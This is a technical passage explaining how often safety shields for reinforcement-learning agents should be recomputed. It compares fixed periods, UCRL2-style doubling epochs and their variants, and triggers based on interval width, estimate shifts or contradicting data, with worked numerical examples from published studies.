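The initial shield may also restrict the agent very little, although Brorholt and colleagues call it the most conservative. Where every action might lead to disaster, the worst case without data gives all actions a score near zero. All of them are then within the 1% margin of the safest action, so the fallback rule allows them all. If so, a long first period would resemble training without a shield, which would help the agent explore but also expose it to more danger. This follows from the shield's definition, but the researchers did not measure it.

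Brorholt and colleagues tested the value of exploration by making the random steps obey the shield. This lowered the reward in antlion and gravity, the same two environments where short periods gave the lowest rewards. The result supports the idea that early shields harm the agent by narrowing its exploration, but only indirectly, because the test did not vary the period.

In Gravity, with a period of 250, the agent ended with −2.32 points and no risk, as if it had headed for an exit without attempting the checkpoints. It did almost the same with the much wider Hoeffding intervals and the default period of 1,000, ending with −2.56 points and no risk. In both cases the shield was probably too cautious for the agent to learn that some checkpoints were worth visiting. None of this explains why short periods gave the best results in sinkholes. Brorholt and colleagues note only that the goals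 there lie far apart, so the outcome depends heavily on what the agent explores.

### Earlier systems

Researchers were using fixed periods several years before anyone compared them. In *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020), Pranger, Bloem and colleagues shielded simulated traffic lights. Their shield overrules the light's controller when the queues at a junction become unbalanced, to reduce waiting rather than prevent accidents. The program updates its estimates continuously, but computes the first new shield after 1,000 simulated seconds and another every 500 seconds after that.

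In their experiments, Pranger and colleagues recomputed the shield every 500 seconds, as did Deixelberger (2021) in *Benchmarking for Adaptive Shielding*, a master's thesis on the same system. The thesis's introduction says that the system computes a new shield when the model and the observations differ by more than a threshold, but the method chapter presents such checks as a possible addition, as do Pranger and colleagues. The simulation paused while the software computed each shield, so computing time did not add to the shield's age.

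In the first experiment, traffic from the east increased after 500 seconds, but the original shield stayed in force for another 500 seconds. Its model could represent queues of at most three cars. In the version that penalized interventions least, this limit rose by one car for the eastern approach at each of the next eight updates, reached 11 after 4,500 seconds and then stayed there. In versions with higher penalties, the shield did little until several updates had enlarged the model. All versions eventually reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with the unshielded controller.

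More frequent updates might have enlarged the model sooner, and shields could be computed fast enough to allow them. Computing a shield took 0.22 seconds for queues of up to ten cars and about 15 seconds for queues of up to 30. Pranger and colleagues updated every 500 seconds throughout, so their results show that regular updates can work but not that 500 seconds was a good choice.

Both systems described so far start from a known transition graph. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) dropped that requirement in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*. Their program learns the states of a simplified model as well as its probabilities, by merging histories whose continuations are statistically similar. Training consists of 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes. After each round, the program learns a new model from all the data collected so far and builds a new shield from that model.

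The first shield allows every action. During training, the program treats an untried action as leaving the agent's safety unchanged, so a lack of data never blocks an action. The shield also restricts random steps, unlike in the algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues. Only the final shield, meant for use after training, treats untried actions as dangerous.

Tappler and colleagues tested this on 24 slippery grids of three types, with 30 repetitions each. In grids where the direct path ran beside pits, shielding made little difference at the three smallest sizes. At the fourth size, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, roughly half as many as unshielded agents needed. At the two largest sizes, unshielded agents did not reach the goal reliably even after 30,000 episodes. Shielding also helped in large grids with walls, but it had almost no effect in the third type,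 where agents easily found safe paths without it. All the experiments used rounds of 1,000 episodes, so the effect of other round lengths was not tested.

In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) also rebuild the shield regularly from a learned model, but their model has no probabilities. Their program stores the observed sequences of actions and outcomes as a tree and merges branches that appear to behave alike. An accident in one situation can then lead the shield to block the same action in similar situations. With little data, merging can easily make a safe action look dangerous. The program therefore merges two branches only if they share a long enough continuation, and it treats untried actions as safe.

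In all seven of their test environments, this shield gave the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour, averaged over 30 runs. In a car-racing game, such episodes fell by about 77% compared with unshielded training, while total running time rose from 128 to 209 minutes. In a small grid with two robots, they fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, while running time rose from 3 to 76 minutes. The largest increase in running time was about two and a half hours, in a self-driving task that took 14 minutes without a shield. Waga and colleagues consider this acceptable for training that can run overnight. In the two-robot grid, the final controllers were also slightly less safe: 73% of test episodes were free of undesired behaviour, compared with 80% without a shield. The researchers suspect that the shield blocked some useful exploration.

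### The best period under steady drift

If the cost of an out-of-date shield grows steadily with its age, the best period has a simple formula. Suppose each resynthesis costs C points of reward, counting both computing time and the relearning that follows. Suppose also that a shield of age t episodes loses a · t points per episode compared with a fresh one. Over a period of u episodes, the losses from age add up to au²/2. Adding C and dividing by u gives the average cost per episode:

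C/u + au/2

The first term falls as the period grows and the second rises. The derivative, −C/u² + a/2, is zero at

u = √(2C/a)

With C = 50 and a = 0.0001, the best period is √1,000,000 = 1,000 episodes. Recomputing and ageing then each cost 0.05 points per episode, for a total of 0.1. (In inventory management, the same formula gives the best size for a regular order.)

A rough guess at C and a is usually good enough. At half or twice the best period, the average cost in this example is 0.125, only a quarter above the minimum. Because the formula takes a square root, an estimate of C four times too high only doubles the period. Larger errors in the period raise the average cost further, to 0.2125 at 250 or 4,000 episodes.

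The relearning cost may depend on the period, because a shield that has been in force longer is likely to change more when it is replaced. If the part of the cost that depends on the period is proportional to u, it adds the same amount per episode whatever the period, so only the fixed part of C affects the best period.

The assumption of linear growth fits steady drift. If the drift is ρ per step, the bound on the extra risk grows by hρ for each step the shield ages. With h = 20, ρ = 10⁻⁶ and five steps per episode, the bound grows by 0.0001 per episode. If an accident is penalized by one point and the risk grows as fast as the bound allows, this gives the value of a used above.

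A safety requirement can force a shorter period than the formula gives. At the same rate of drift, the maximum age of 1,000 steps calculated earlier for a robust shield is only 200 five-step episodes. Meeting the requirement with a fixed period therefore raises the average cost from 0.1 to 0.26 points per episode.

The formula also covers sudden, random changes. If a change happens once in 10,000 episodes on average, and the agent then loses one point per episode until the next update, the expected loss again grows by 0.0001 with each episode since the last update, and the best period is still 1,000 episodes. But after each change the agent waits 500 episodes on average for a new shield, and sometimes nearly 1,000, even if the change is obvious from the data within 50.

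### Why learning calls for longer and longer periods

Under steady drift, each interval between recomputations resembles the last, so the best interval length stays the same. This requires the program to discard old data at a steady rate too, or its estimates fall further and further behind. Pranger and colleagues multiply the old counts for a state and action by a constant, usually 0.3, each time a new observation arrives, which gives the newest observation about 70% of the weight. Other values of the constant made little difference to waiting times in their experiments.

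When the environment stays the same and the program is only refining its model of it, each new batch of data matters less than the last. The width of a Hoeffding interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits. If visits grow in proportion to episodes, the intervals narrow by 29% between episodes 1,000 and 2,000, but by only 5% between episodes 9,000 and 10,000. Recomputing the shield every 1,000 episodes uses the same computing time for both updates.

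The square-root formula can show how fast the period should grow. Suppose the reward lost to uncertainty is proportional to the width of the intervals, so that after n episodes it is c/√n for some constant c. The gap between a shield computed at that point and a freshly computed one then grows by roughly c/(2n^1.5) points per episode, as long as the older shield's age is small compared with n. Substituting this rate for a gives a best period proportional to n^0.75. If 1,000 episodes is the best period after 10,000 episodes of training, the best period after 160,000 is 8,000.

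Brorholt and colleagues found the same diminishing returns. They tracked the average total variation distance between the learned and true probabilities, and the first update reduced it by far the most. Later updates continued to refine the estimates for transitions the agent used often but barely changed the average. A fixed period that suits the early updates therefore wastes more and more computation as training goes on, whereas the doubling rule lengthens the interval between updates as data accumulates.

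## Recomputing when the data have doubled

The doubling rule comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where it determines when an algorithm replaces its policy. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, used it in an algorithm called UCRL2, and many later algorithms kept it. Their proof shows why a policy computed from only half of the current data loses so little, but only part of that proof applies to shields.

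### How UCRL2 works

UCRL2 learns in one run without resets. The agent knows the S states and A actions, but not the transition probabilities or the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Every state must be reachable from every other. The diameter D is the average travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, under the fastest policy for that journey. Regret is the best possible long-run average reward times the number of steps T, minus the reward the agent has collected.

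An epoch is the stretch between two recomputations. At its start, the program freezes the visit counts. For each pair of a state and an action, it calculates the average reward and how often each next state followed. It then forms a set of plausible models, which contains every model close enough to these figures. For a pair with N visits at step t, the sum of the absolute differences between the plausible and the observed transition probabilities may be at most

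√( 14 S · ln(2At/δ) / N )

A similar formula limits the rewards. The allowed distance between distributions shrinks with the square root of N, as a Hoeffding interval does, but it is far wider. On the nine-cell tilted floor, after 50,000 steps and 185 visits to a pair, it is 3.3 with δ = 0.05. Two distributions can be at most 2 apart on this measure, so every slide probability from 0 to 1 is still plausible. Narrowing the range to 10 percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 50,000 visits. The distance is this large because the proof requires the true model to lie in the set at every step and for every pair at once.

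Next, the program searches for the model in the set and the policy that together give the highest average reward. The search works backwards, as when computing an optimistic shield, but uses reward in place of safety. In each round, it moves as much probability as the distance allows from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one.

The agent follows the resulting policy until it reaches a state where it has already taken the policy's action as often during the epoch as before it. The epoch then ends. For an action it had never tried, one use is enough. If the robot had moved right from the cell above the pit 185 times before the epoch, it may do so another 185 times. When it next reaches that cell and the policy's action is to move right, the program computes a new policy from all the data.

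Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most 34·DS·√(AT ln(T/δ)). They also prove that for any algorithm there is an MDP on which the expected regret is at least 0.015·√(DSAT). Both bounds grow with the square root of T, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The upper bound is too loose to predict the regret of a realistic run. For 400 states, four actions and a million steps, it exceeds 110 million even if D is 1, but an agent can lose at most one million points in that time.

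### How many recomputations the rule allows

The number of epochs has a much more useful bound, which follows from counting the epochs each pair can end. The first visit to a pair can end one epoch. After that, the pair can end an epoch only by doubling its count. A pair visited n times in total has doubled its count at most log₂ n times, so it has ended at most 1 + log₂ n epochs.

Adding this up over all SA pairs gives the total. Because the logarithm flattens out, the sum is largest when the visits are spread evenly, with T/(SA) for each pair, provided T is well above SA. One more epoch may still be running at the end, so

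number of epochs ≤ SA · (1 + log₂(T/(SA))) + 1 ≤ SA · log₂(8T/(SA))

The last step holds with 2SA to spare because log₂ 8 = 3. Jaksch and colleagues prove the looser form for all T ≥ SA. Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, keep the plain doubling rule in a later algorithm and state the bound as SA · (log₂(T/(SA)) + 1).

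An environment with 400 states and four actions has 1,600 state-action pairs. Over a million steps, the tighter form allows about 16,500 recomputations and the looser form about 19,700, which would take about 11 hours at two seconds each. Most recomputations would come early. The tighter form allows 5,800 in the first 10,000 steps, and each tenfold increase in the length of the run adds only about 5,300.

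A real run may need far fewer recomputations than the bound allows. It reaches the bound only if the pairs' counts double one at a time, each ending an epoch. If the agent divides its time among the pairs in constant proportions, all the counts double at about the same time, and one recomputation covers them all. After an early phase with many first visits, the program would then recompute only about once each time the total count doubles.

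### What older data cost

The policy is computed with intervals whose width is proportional to 1/√N, where N is a pair's visit count at the start of the epoch. In the regret proof, the main part of the loss at each step is at most proportional to this width, so v visits to the pair during the epoch add at most a constant times v/√N to the total.

If the program recomputed the policy before every visit, the n visits to a pair would add up to

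1/√1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n ≈ 2√n

Under the doubling rule, the worst case is a count that doubles in every epoch. Epochs that start with counts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 add √1, √2, √4 and √8. Each term is √2 times the one before, so the series adds up to at most

√n / (√2 − 1) = (√2 + 1) · √n ≈ 2.41√n

Jaksch and colleagues prove by induction that the limit of 2.41√n holds for any sequence of epochs in which no count more than doubles. The delay therefore raises this part of the regret bound by only about 21%. The sum over all state-action pairs is at most 2.41·√(SAT).

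The same series works for other growth factors. If an epoch ends when a count has grown by a fraction f, the worst-case sum is (√(1 + f) + 1)·√n for large counts.

| Growth that ends an epoch | Worst-case sum | Recomputations per pair, compared with doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.05√n | 7.3 times as many |
| 50% | 2.22√n | 1.7 times as many |
| 100% (doubling) | 2.41√n | the same |
| 300% | 3.00√n | half as many |
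| 900% | 4.16√n | 0.3 times as many |

The choice of doubling in this table is arbitrary. If resynthesis is slow, an engineer could wait for the counts to quadruple, which would halve the number of recomputations and raise the sum by a quarter.

Frequent recomputation also increases the regret bound. When a new policy takes over, the agent may be in a poor state for it and can lose up to D points of reward while getting to a better one. Over all epochs, this adds at most D times the number of epochs to the bound. For an algorithm that replaced its policy at every step, this term would be D · T, which is more than the algorithm could possibly lose. The doubling rule therefore keeps the regret bound small as well as saving computing time.

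If the priority is to recompute as few times as possible, the growth factor can vary. Suppose the agent will visit a pair n = 1,000,000 times, and the program recomputes the policy after n^(1/2), n^(3/4), n^(7/8) and n^(15/16) visits, or about 1,000, 31,600, 178,000 and 422,000. Each epoch then adds at most √n = 1,000 to the sum. The second, for example, adds less than 31,600/√1,000. The total is about 4,300, compared with at most 2,400 for doubling, but the program recomputes four times instead of 20. The number of recomputations grows only as log log n. However, the engineer has to know n in advance, and the agent makes the first 1,000 visits under a policy computed without any data on the pair.

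### Doubling the total instead of each count

A simpler rule is to start a new epoch whenever the total number of steps has doubled. In a run of a million steps this happens about 20 times, however many states and actions there are. At two seconds each, those recomputations would take about 40 seconds.

The saving increases the loss for pairs that the agent starts to use late. Suppose a pair has 100 visits at the last recomputation, at step 524,288, and the new policy leads the agent to use it 100,000 times in the rest of the run. This adds 100,000/√100 = 10,000 to the sum of v/√N. With a separate check on each count, the pair's total could not exceed about 760. No constant factor limits the loss under the coarser rule, because the agent can suddenly start using a rarely tried pair often.

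A newly computed shield may allow an action for the first time because a few tries happened to end safely. If the action opens a shortcut, the agent will use it constantly, and the accidents that follow will not change the shield until the total amount of data has doubled.

A compromise is to check the individual counts, but only once every 1,000 steps. That limits a million-step run to 1,000 recomputations, and no count can overshoot its doubling point by more than 1,000 visits.

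### What carries over to shields

The bound on the number of recomputations applies unchanged when the program computes a shield instead of a policy, even if the shielded agent keeps changing its policy during the epoch, because the proof uses only visit counts. If the program checks the counts only between episodes, as in the algorithm of Brorholt and colleagues, a count may overshoot the doubling threshold by up to one episode's visits, but this can't increase the number of recomputations.

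The regret proof does not carry over to shields because it relies on a loss that shrinks smoothly as the intervals narrow, whereas a shield either allows an action or blocks it. On the tilted floor, a robust shield with a limit of 20% allows the crossing only after about 4,600 visits. If only that state-action pair's count triggers recomputation, the shield is recomputed when the count reaches a power of two. At 4,096 visits the upper bound on the risk is 20.1%, so the shield continues to block the move until the next recomputation at 8,192. Since the robot tries the blocked move only about once in 80 decisions, the extra 3,600 visits take roughly 290,000 decisions. The robot loses about 190,000 points during that time, on top of the 250,000 it loses before enough data exist.

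The doubling rule still gives a weaker guarantee. If an action's estimate is stable and its own interval clears the limit after n visits, the rule triggers a recomputation before the count reaches 2n, so the number of visits needed to change the shield can at most almost double. The same holds for dangerous actions under an optimistic shield. A crossing with a true risk of 25% takes about 740 visits to rule out, and the next power of two is 1,024, so the robot makes about 285 unnecessary attempts, of which about 70 end in the pit. In the worst case it would make nearly 740, with about 185 falls. Recomputing at a fixed interval caps the number of unnecessary attempts, whereas doubling limits them only in proportion to the attempts already made.

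Even this guarantee assumes that the agent keeps trying the action. In UCRL2 it does so when the action matters, because the agent keeps choosing an action that looks better than it is until the data correct the estimate. But if a robust shield blocks an action, the agent tries it only on random steps. Without random steps, the action's visit count never doubles. If the agent tries the action once in every 80 decisions, a count of 185 takes about 14,800 decisions to double.

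The rule also triggers recomputations that can't change the shield. In the top row of the tilted floor, a slide only takes the robot to the middle row, from which it can still escape. Moves from the top row therefore have a safety score of 1 whatever the slide probability, yet each doubling of their counts triggers another recomputation. In a large environment, most of the 19,700 recomputations might return the shield already in force. Doubling a count narrows its interval by a factor of √2, which affects the shield only when the risk limit is nearby.

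Drift causes a different problem, because epochs lengthen as data accumulate and give the environment more time to change. In the earlier example with a drift of 10⁻⁶ per step, the engineer had to replace a robust shield within 1,000 steps. If the shield is recomputed only when the total count doubles, every epoch that starts after step 1,000 exceeds this limit. An epoch that starts at step 500,000 lasts another 500,000 steps, during which the transition probabilities may shift by up to 0.5. Checking whether individual counts have doubled helps only if some of them are still small.

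For environments that change abruptly, Jaksch and colleagues restart UCRL2 from scratch at planned times. If the run has ℓ phases with constant probabilities, the i-th restart comes at step i³/ℓ². Regret over T steps then grows no faster than ℓ^(1/3) · T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor and terms for the size of the environment. With ten phases in a million steps, the agent restarts about 460 times, or about once every 2,150 steps. If the environment has 1,600 pairs, the agent would collect little more than one observation per pair on average before each restart discards the data. A robust shield computed from so little data would hardly differ from the classical one.

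Discarding data gradually avoids these fresh starts, but it also changes how the doubling rule works. If the program keeps only the latest 500 visits to each pair, a well-used pair's count stays at 500, and the rule starts a new epoch after every 500 visits, which is a fixed interval measured in visits instead of steps.

### Adding a performance check

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) combines doubling epochs with a constraint that must hold throughout training. In its setting, a company already has a reasonably good policy, called the baseline. At every point during training, the learning agent's expected total reward must be at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned. The constraint limits lost reward, not accidents, but it poses a similar difficulty because the program must decide at the start of an epoch what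 the agent may do until the epoch ends.

The conservative UCRL2 algorithm first computes an optimistic policy in the usual way, then evaluates it under the worst plausible model. If the expected reward so far plus the worst-case reward for the coming epoch meets the constraint, the agent follows the optimistic policy. Otherwise, it follows the baseline for the epoch and uses the resulting data to improve the model.

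The check needs to know how long the epoch will last, and the doubling rule does not fix this in advance. It implies only that an epoch can't be longer than the whole run before it. Suppose the baseline earns 0.565 per step, α is 0.05, and the agent has followed the baseline for 10,000 steps. It is then about 280 points above the required total. A new policy might earn only 0.40 per step in the worst case, which is 0.137 below the requirement. An epoch of 10,000 steps could use up 1,370 points, so the check would have to reject the policy. An epoch of 1,000 steps could use up only 137, and the policy would pass. (This leaves out the allowance that the algorithm makes for the time a new policy needs to settle down.)

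Garcelon and colleagues therefore add a rule from Ouyang and colleagues' (2017) work on Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random according to its probability given the data and follows the best policy for that model. An epoch ends when some count has doubled or when the epoch has become one step longer than the previous one, so the check can be computed for a coming epoch at most one step longer than the last.

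This second condition makes the epochs grow much more slowly. Even without any doublings, their lengths can be at most 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a million steps need at least 1,400 epochs. Doublings cut some epochs short, which increases the number. With 1,600 pairs, the worst case is about 180,000 epochs, because the bound now grows with √T instead of log T. In return, the condition puts a firm limit on the shield's age. The lengths from 1 to 1,000 add up to about 500,000, so no epoch can exceed the 1,000 steps of the drift example during the first half of a million-step run.

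The regret guarantee for the Thompson sampling algorithm is less secure. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, point out that it requires a single limit on how much the starting state can affect the total reward, which must hold for every model the algorithm might draw. They argue that no finite limit is likely to exist for most of the usual ways of drawing models. The limit on epoch length doesn't depend on this assumption.

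Conservative UCRL2's regret grows with √T, as UCRL2's does, and it meets its constraint with high probability. Its proof assumes that every policy, however bad, keeps reaching every state, which is a stronger assumption than UCRL2 makes. A floor with an inescapable pit violates this assumption. The number of steps on which the algorithm follows the baseline can also grow with √T, whereas in problems without states it can stay constant.

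Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a stock-control problem with room for six items, averaging over 100 runs of 70,000 steps. The baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Conservative UCRL2 met the constraint at every level of α they tried, while ordinary UCRL2 often violated it in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. Conservative UCRL2 learned more slowly at the start, when the agent mostly had to follow the baseline. In these runs, the program also re-evaluated earlier policies with newer data, which improves performance, but the regret proof does not cover this step.

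### Stopping for a new state or for many small changes

A count of zero can't double, so the plain doubling rule handles unvisited state-action pairs only one at a time. Fruit and colleagues changed this in TUCRL, an algorithm for environments where some of the listed states may be unreachable. UCRL2 does badly there because it optimistically assumes that every unvisited state offers the highest reward, and it keeps trying to reach them. TUCRL keeps a list of the states the agent has reached, and after enough failed attempts it treats transitions to other states as impossible. It ends an epoch as soon as the agent enters a state it had not visited before the epoch began. To keep the algorithm from stalling, the agent always takes at least one action per epoch.

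Each state can be new only once, so this condition adds at most 400 recomputations in an environment with 400 states. That could be worth the time for a shield, because the program has no data on any action in a new state, and discovering that a transition to that state is possible may affect the scores of the actions that led to it. A system such as that of Tappler and colleagues, which has to learn the states as well as the probabilities, would benefit most.

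Under plain doubling, many small changes can also add up without ending the epoch. For example, a hundred counts may each have grown by 90%. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, found that this can make epochs too long for their regret proof. For each state-action pair, their extended doubling rule divides the number of visits during the epoch by the number before it. The epoch ends when these ratios add up to 1, which happens if one count has doubled or two have each grown by half. Together with narrower confidence intervals, the rule gives their algorithm a regret bound that matches the lower bound of Jaksch and colleagues, apart from logarithmic factors.

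Tossou and colleagues show that the worst-case number of epochs is still at most SA · log₂(8T/(SA)). The reason is that multiplying growth factors gives at least as much as adding the growth. If the counts grow by fractions x₁, x₂ and so on that add up to 1, then

(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃) … ≥ 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + … = 2

So every epoch at least doubles the product of all the counts, unless it ends with a first visit. That product can double at most SA · log₂(T/(SA)) times in T steps.

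The two rules share a bound but can differ greatly in ordinary runs. Suppose each of the 1,600 pairs has 500 visits and the agent continues to spread its visits evenly. Under plain doubling, the epoch lasts until some pair has 500 new visits, which may take up to 800,000 steps. Under the extended rule, it ends after 500 steps across all pairs, when each count has grown by less than 0.1% on average. From the point where pairs average one visit each to the millionth step, an agent that visits all pairs evenly would go through about 10,300 epochs under the extended rule. Under plain doubling, it would go through about ten if the counts rose exactly in step.

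Adding up changes makes sense for a shield because an action's score depends on many later transitions, so several small corrections can together push it across the limit. But the extended rule weights a pair beside the pit the same as one in a safe corner. When resynthesis takes a lot of computation, the rule would use most of it on changes too small to matter.

### Why mistakes come in long runs

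An algorithm can have low total regret and still behave badly for long stretches. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) shows that the doubling rule makes this unavoidable in a large class of environments.

Optimistic algorithms never stop testing inferior actions. Their required confidence level rises during training, so the confidence interval of a neglected action slowly widens. Eventually the interval is wide enough that the action might be the best, and the algorithm switches to a policy that uses it. Boone and Gaujal define an exploration time as the moment when the algorithm switches from a policy that is optimal from the current state to one that may take an inferior action.

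They then measure the expected regret over the next T steps. If t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on are the exploration times, the regret of exploration is

RegExp(T) = lim sup E[ regret from step tᵢ to step tᵢ + T ], as i → ∞

The lim sup is the highest level that this expected regret keeps returning to, no matter how late in training. It excludes the early phase, when every algorithm makes mistakes. The measure is undefined in environments where exploration eventually ends.

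Under the doubling rule, the regret of exploration grows linearly with T, the fastest possible rate. An algorithm that keeps exploring must visit every state-action pair again and again, so all the counts grow without limit. An epoch ends only when some count doubles, which means the shortest possible epoch also grows without limit. So for any T, every epoch eventually lasts longer than T steps. A bad policy adopted after that point stays in use for all T steps and adds a roughly constant amount of regret at each one.

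Suppose a bad policy uses an inferior action once every five steps and loses 0.1 points per step on average. If the agent has tried that action 100 times before, the epoch may last 500 steps and lose 50 points. The next time, with 200 earlier tries, it may last 1,000 steps and lose 100 points. These bad epochs also become rarer, which is why the total regret stays low. But late in training, the agent would work well for a long time and then repeat the same mistake for longer than ever before.

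Boone and Gaujal prove this for environments where every policy keeps returning to every state. Their proof applies to any rule that requires a count to grow by an amount that itself increases without limit, so waiting for 10% growth instead of doubling would not solve the problem. They list eight affected algorithms, including UCRL2 and Zhang and Ji's algorithm, though the theorem needs small adjustments to cover some of them.

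Their replacement lets the required growth shrink over time. An epoch that started at step t ends when some count exceeds 1 + f(t) times its value at the start, where f(t) falls towards zero. In most of their experiments, f(t) is √(ln t / t). For an epoch that starts at the millionth step, this is about 0.0037, so one more visit to a pair with 200 visits ends the epoch, while a pair with 250,000 visits needs about 930 more.

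This works because a new observation changes the estimate for a rare action more than for a common one. In the long run, the agent takes inferior actions only about log t times, but it takes the actions of the best policy in proportion to t. One more try of an inferior action therefore noticeably narrows its interval and lowers its optimistic value, while the interval of a common action barely moves, apart from some noise. After a few tries, the inferior action no longer looks best, and the agent returns to the good policy if it recomputes it soon enough.

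The guarantee applies to KLUCRL, a variant of UCRL2 with tighter confidence regions, and has three parts. If f(t) shrinks no faster than 1/√t, the worst-case regret over all environments of a given diameter keeps the same bound as with doubling. For a fixed environment, the regret grows at most like log T · log log T, compared with log T for doubling. If f(t) shrinks faster than 1/log t, the regret of exploration grows only with log T.

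The last two parts need further assumptions. Tiny changes in the rewards must not change which actions are optimal. The algorithm must also know which transitions are possible, unless every action can lead to every state. Brorholt and colleagues already assume a known transition graph for their shields.

Boone and Gaujal ran UCRL2, KLUCRL and a third algorithm with both the doubling rule and the new rule. On a random environment with five states and two actions, averaged over 256 runs, the new rule lowered the total regret of all three and made the bad stretches much shorter, though a few long ones remained. To estimate the regret of exploration, they used a three-state version of RiverSwim, a standard test that is hard to learn, and took the worst window after any exploration time between steps 100,000 and 1,000,000. For all three algorithms, the loss grew linearly with the length of the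 window under the doubling rule and more slowly under the new rule.

In environments this small, computing a policy takes almost no time. With 1,600 pairs and a million steps, Boone and Gaujal's bound on the number of epochs is about three million, more than the number of steps. Near the end of the run, the next visit to any pair with fewer than about 270 visits ends the epoch. Recomputing a shield at every step, at two seconds each, would take 23 days.

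The underlying problem can still affect shields. Suppose an agent has tried an action 1,000 times, and an optimistic shield with widening intervals then unblocks it, although its true risk is 25%. Under plain doubling, the agent may use the action 1,000 more times and have about 250 accidents before that count triggers a recomputation. With f = 0.0037, the program recomputes the shield after four more uses and about one accident.

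An engineer could apply the finer threshold only to actions the shield has just started to allow, and keep the doubling rule for all others. Boone and Gaujal's theorem does not cover this mixed rule. But the mixed rule would add only about one early recomputation for each newly allowed action, instead of one at almost every step.

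## Recomputing when the model has changed

The doubling rule depends only on the number of observations. A trigger can also depend on their content, starting a recomputation only when the data conflict with the model used to compute the current shield or could change which actions the shield allows. Engineers can choose from five kinds of data-based trigger.

| Trigger | A recomputation starts when | Extra data to store | Work per step |
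|---|---|---|---|
| Interval width | an interval has narrowed by a set factor | visit counts at the last resynthesis | one comparison |
| Estimate shift | an estimated probability has moved by a set distance | transition counts at the last resynthesis | one subtraction per possible outcome |
| Contradiction | recent outcomes fall outside the shield's interval | the latest outcomes of each action | one update of a running total |
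| Margin | new data could carry an action across the risk limit | safety scores for every number of remaining steps | one evaluation of the formula for P per step of the horizon |
| Event | something happens that the model rules out | the possible transitions, or rules about the environment | one lookup |

Suppose the robot on the tilted floor has tried the crossing 5,000 times and slid into the pit 900 times. The Hoeffding interval for the risk runs from 16.1% to 19.9%, so a robust shield with a limit of 20% allows the move. Then someone spills oil above the pit, and the risk jumps to 60%. A learning agent would eventually avoid the crossing by itself, but if it keeps trying to cross, the number of falls depends on what triggers the shield's recomputation.

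### Narrower intervals

The width trigger compares an action's current interval width, w_now, with the width w_old that the shield used:

w_now ≤ c · w_old

Because the width of a Hoeffding interval is proportional to 1/√N, waiting for it to shrink to c times its earlier width is the same as waiting for the visit count N to grow by a factor of 1/c². Setting c = 1/√2, or about 0.71, gives the doubling rule, while c = 1/2 requires four times the data.

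The equivalence depends on the type of interval. With a wide prior and the default settings of Brorholt and colleagues, a linearly updating interval has a width of 10/(N + 10) after N visits, so it shrinks much faster than a Hoeffding interval. After 185 visits, narrowing it by a factor of 1/√2 takes 81 more visits, compared with 185 more for a Hoeffding interval.

A trigger that waits for the interval to narrow by a fixed amount, such as five percentage points, rather than by a factor, eventually stops firing. Starting from 185 visits and a width of 20 points, it fires after about 330, 745 and 3,010 visits. The remaining width is then just under five points, so the trigger can never fire again. If the estimated risk is 18%, the upper bound at the last recomputation is 20.5%, and the shield blocks the crossing permanently, even though recomputing after 4,600 visits would allow it.

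The width trigger also does not detect the oil. The interval keeps narrowing as the robot keeps falling into the pit, and the next recomputation comes after another 5,000 attempts, about 3,000 of which end in a fall.

### A shift in the estimate

Another trigger measures how far the estimated probabilities have moved since the last resynthesis:

½ · Σ |T_now(s, a, s′) − T_old(s, a, s′)| ≥ d

This is the total variation distance again.

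If the program averages over all its data, old observations hold the estimate back. Suppose the true risk changes by Δ after N visits. After n more visits, the estimate has moved by about Δ · n/(N + n), so it reaches the distance d at

n = N · d / (Δ − d)

With N = 5,000, Δ = 0.42 and d = 0.05, this takes 676 attempts, including about 405 falls. A change smaller than d never triggers a recomputation.

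With little data, the trigger instead fires too easily. If two of the first ten attempts ended in a slide, a slide on the eleventh raises the estimate from 20% to 27%, which is enough to set off the trigger.

An estimate can also stay the same while more data make it more precise. If the estimated risk remains at 18%, the shift trigger never fires, and a robust shield keeps blocking the crossing however many attempts the robot makes. The shift trigger therefore suits shields built from point estimates, but a robust shield also needs the width trigger.

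### Data that contradict the shield

The oil becomes obvious much sooner if the program looks at recent attempts separately. Let r be the share of slides in the last m attempts, and let the shield's interval run from l to u. The contradiction trigger fires when

r > u + √( ln(2/α) / (2m) )  or  r < l − √( ln(2/α) / (2m) )

The square root allows for random variation. If the true risk lies in the interval, a single test gives a false alarm with probability at most α.

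With α = 0.01 and m = 100, the program needs 37 slides in the last 100 attempts to conclude that the risk exceeds 19.9%. An exact binomial test at the same level needs only 32. Before the spill, the window contains about 18 slides. Each attempt on the oil raises that count by about 0.42 on average, so the exact test reaches its threshold after about 34 attempts and 20 falls.

A contradiction on the upper side is urgent because the robust shield's guarantee no longer holds. On the lower side, the crossing is safer than the model assumes, and a delay costs only reward. (For moves with several outcomes, the dangerous side is whichever one makes accidents more likely.)

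When the program recomputes the shield, it also has to discard the older observations or reduce their weight. After 34 attempts on the oil, the average over all 5,034 attempts is still only 18.3%, and a shield computed from that average would be little better than the old one.

When new data fall outside the current interval, the method of linearly updating intervals gives the earlier interval less weight. Brorholt and colleagues use this to improve the estimate, but it does not start a recomputation.

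### Event-triggered learning in control

Control engineers have tested contradiction triggers much more thoroughly, though on controllers and predictions rather than shields. In event-triggered learning, a system keeps its model until observations contradict it, then learns a new one.

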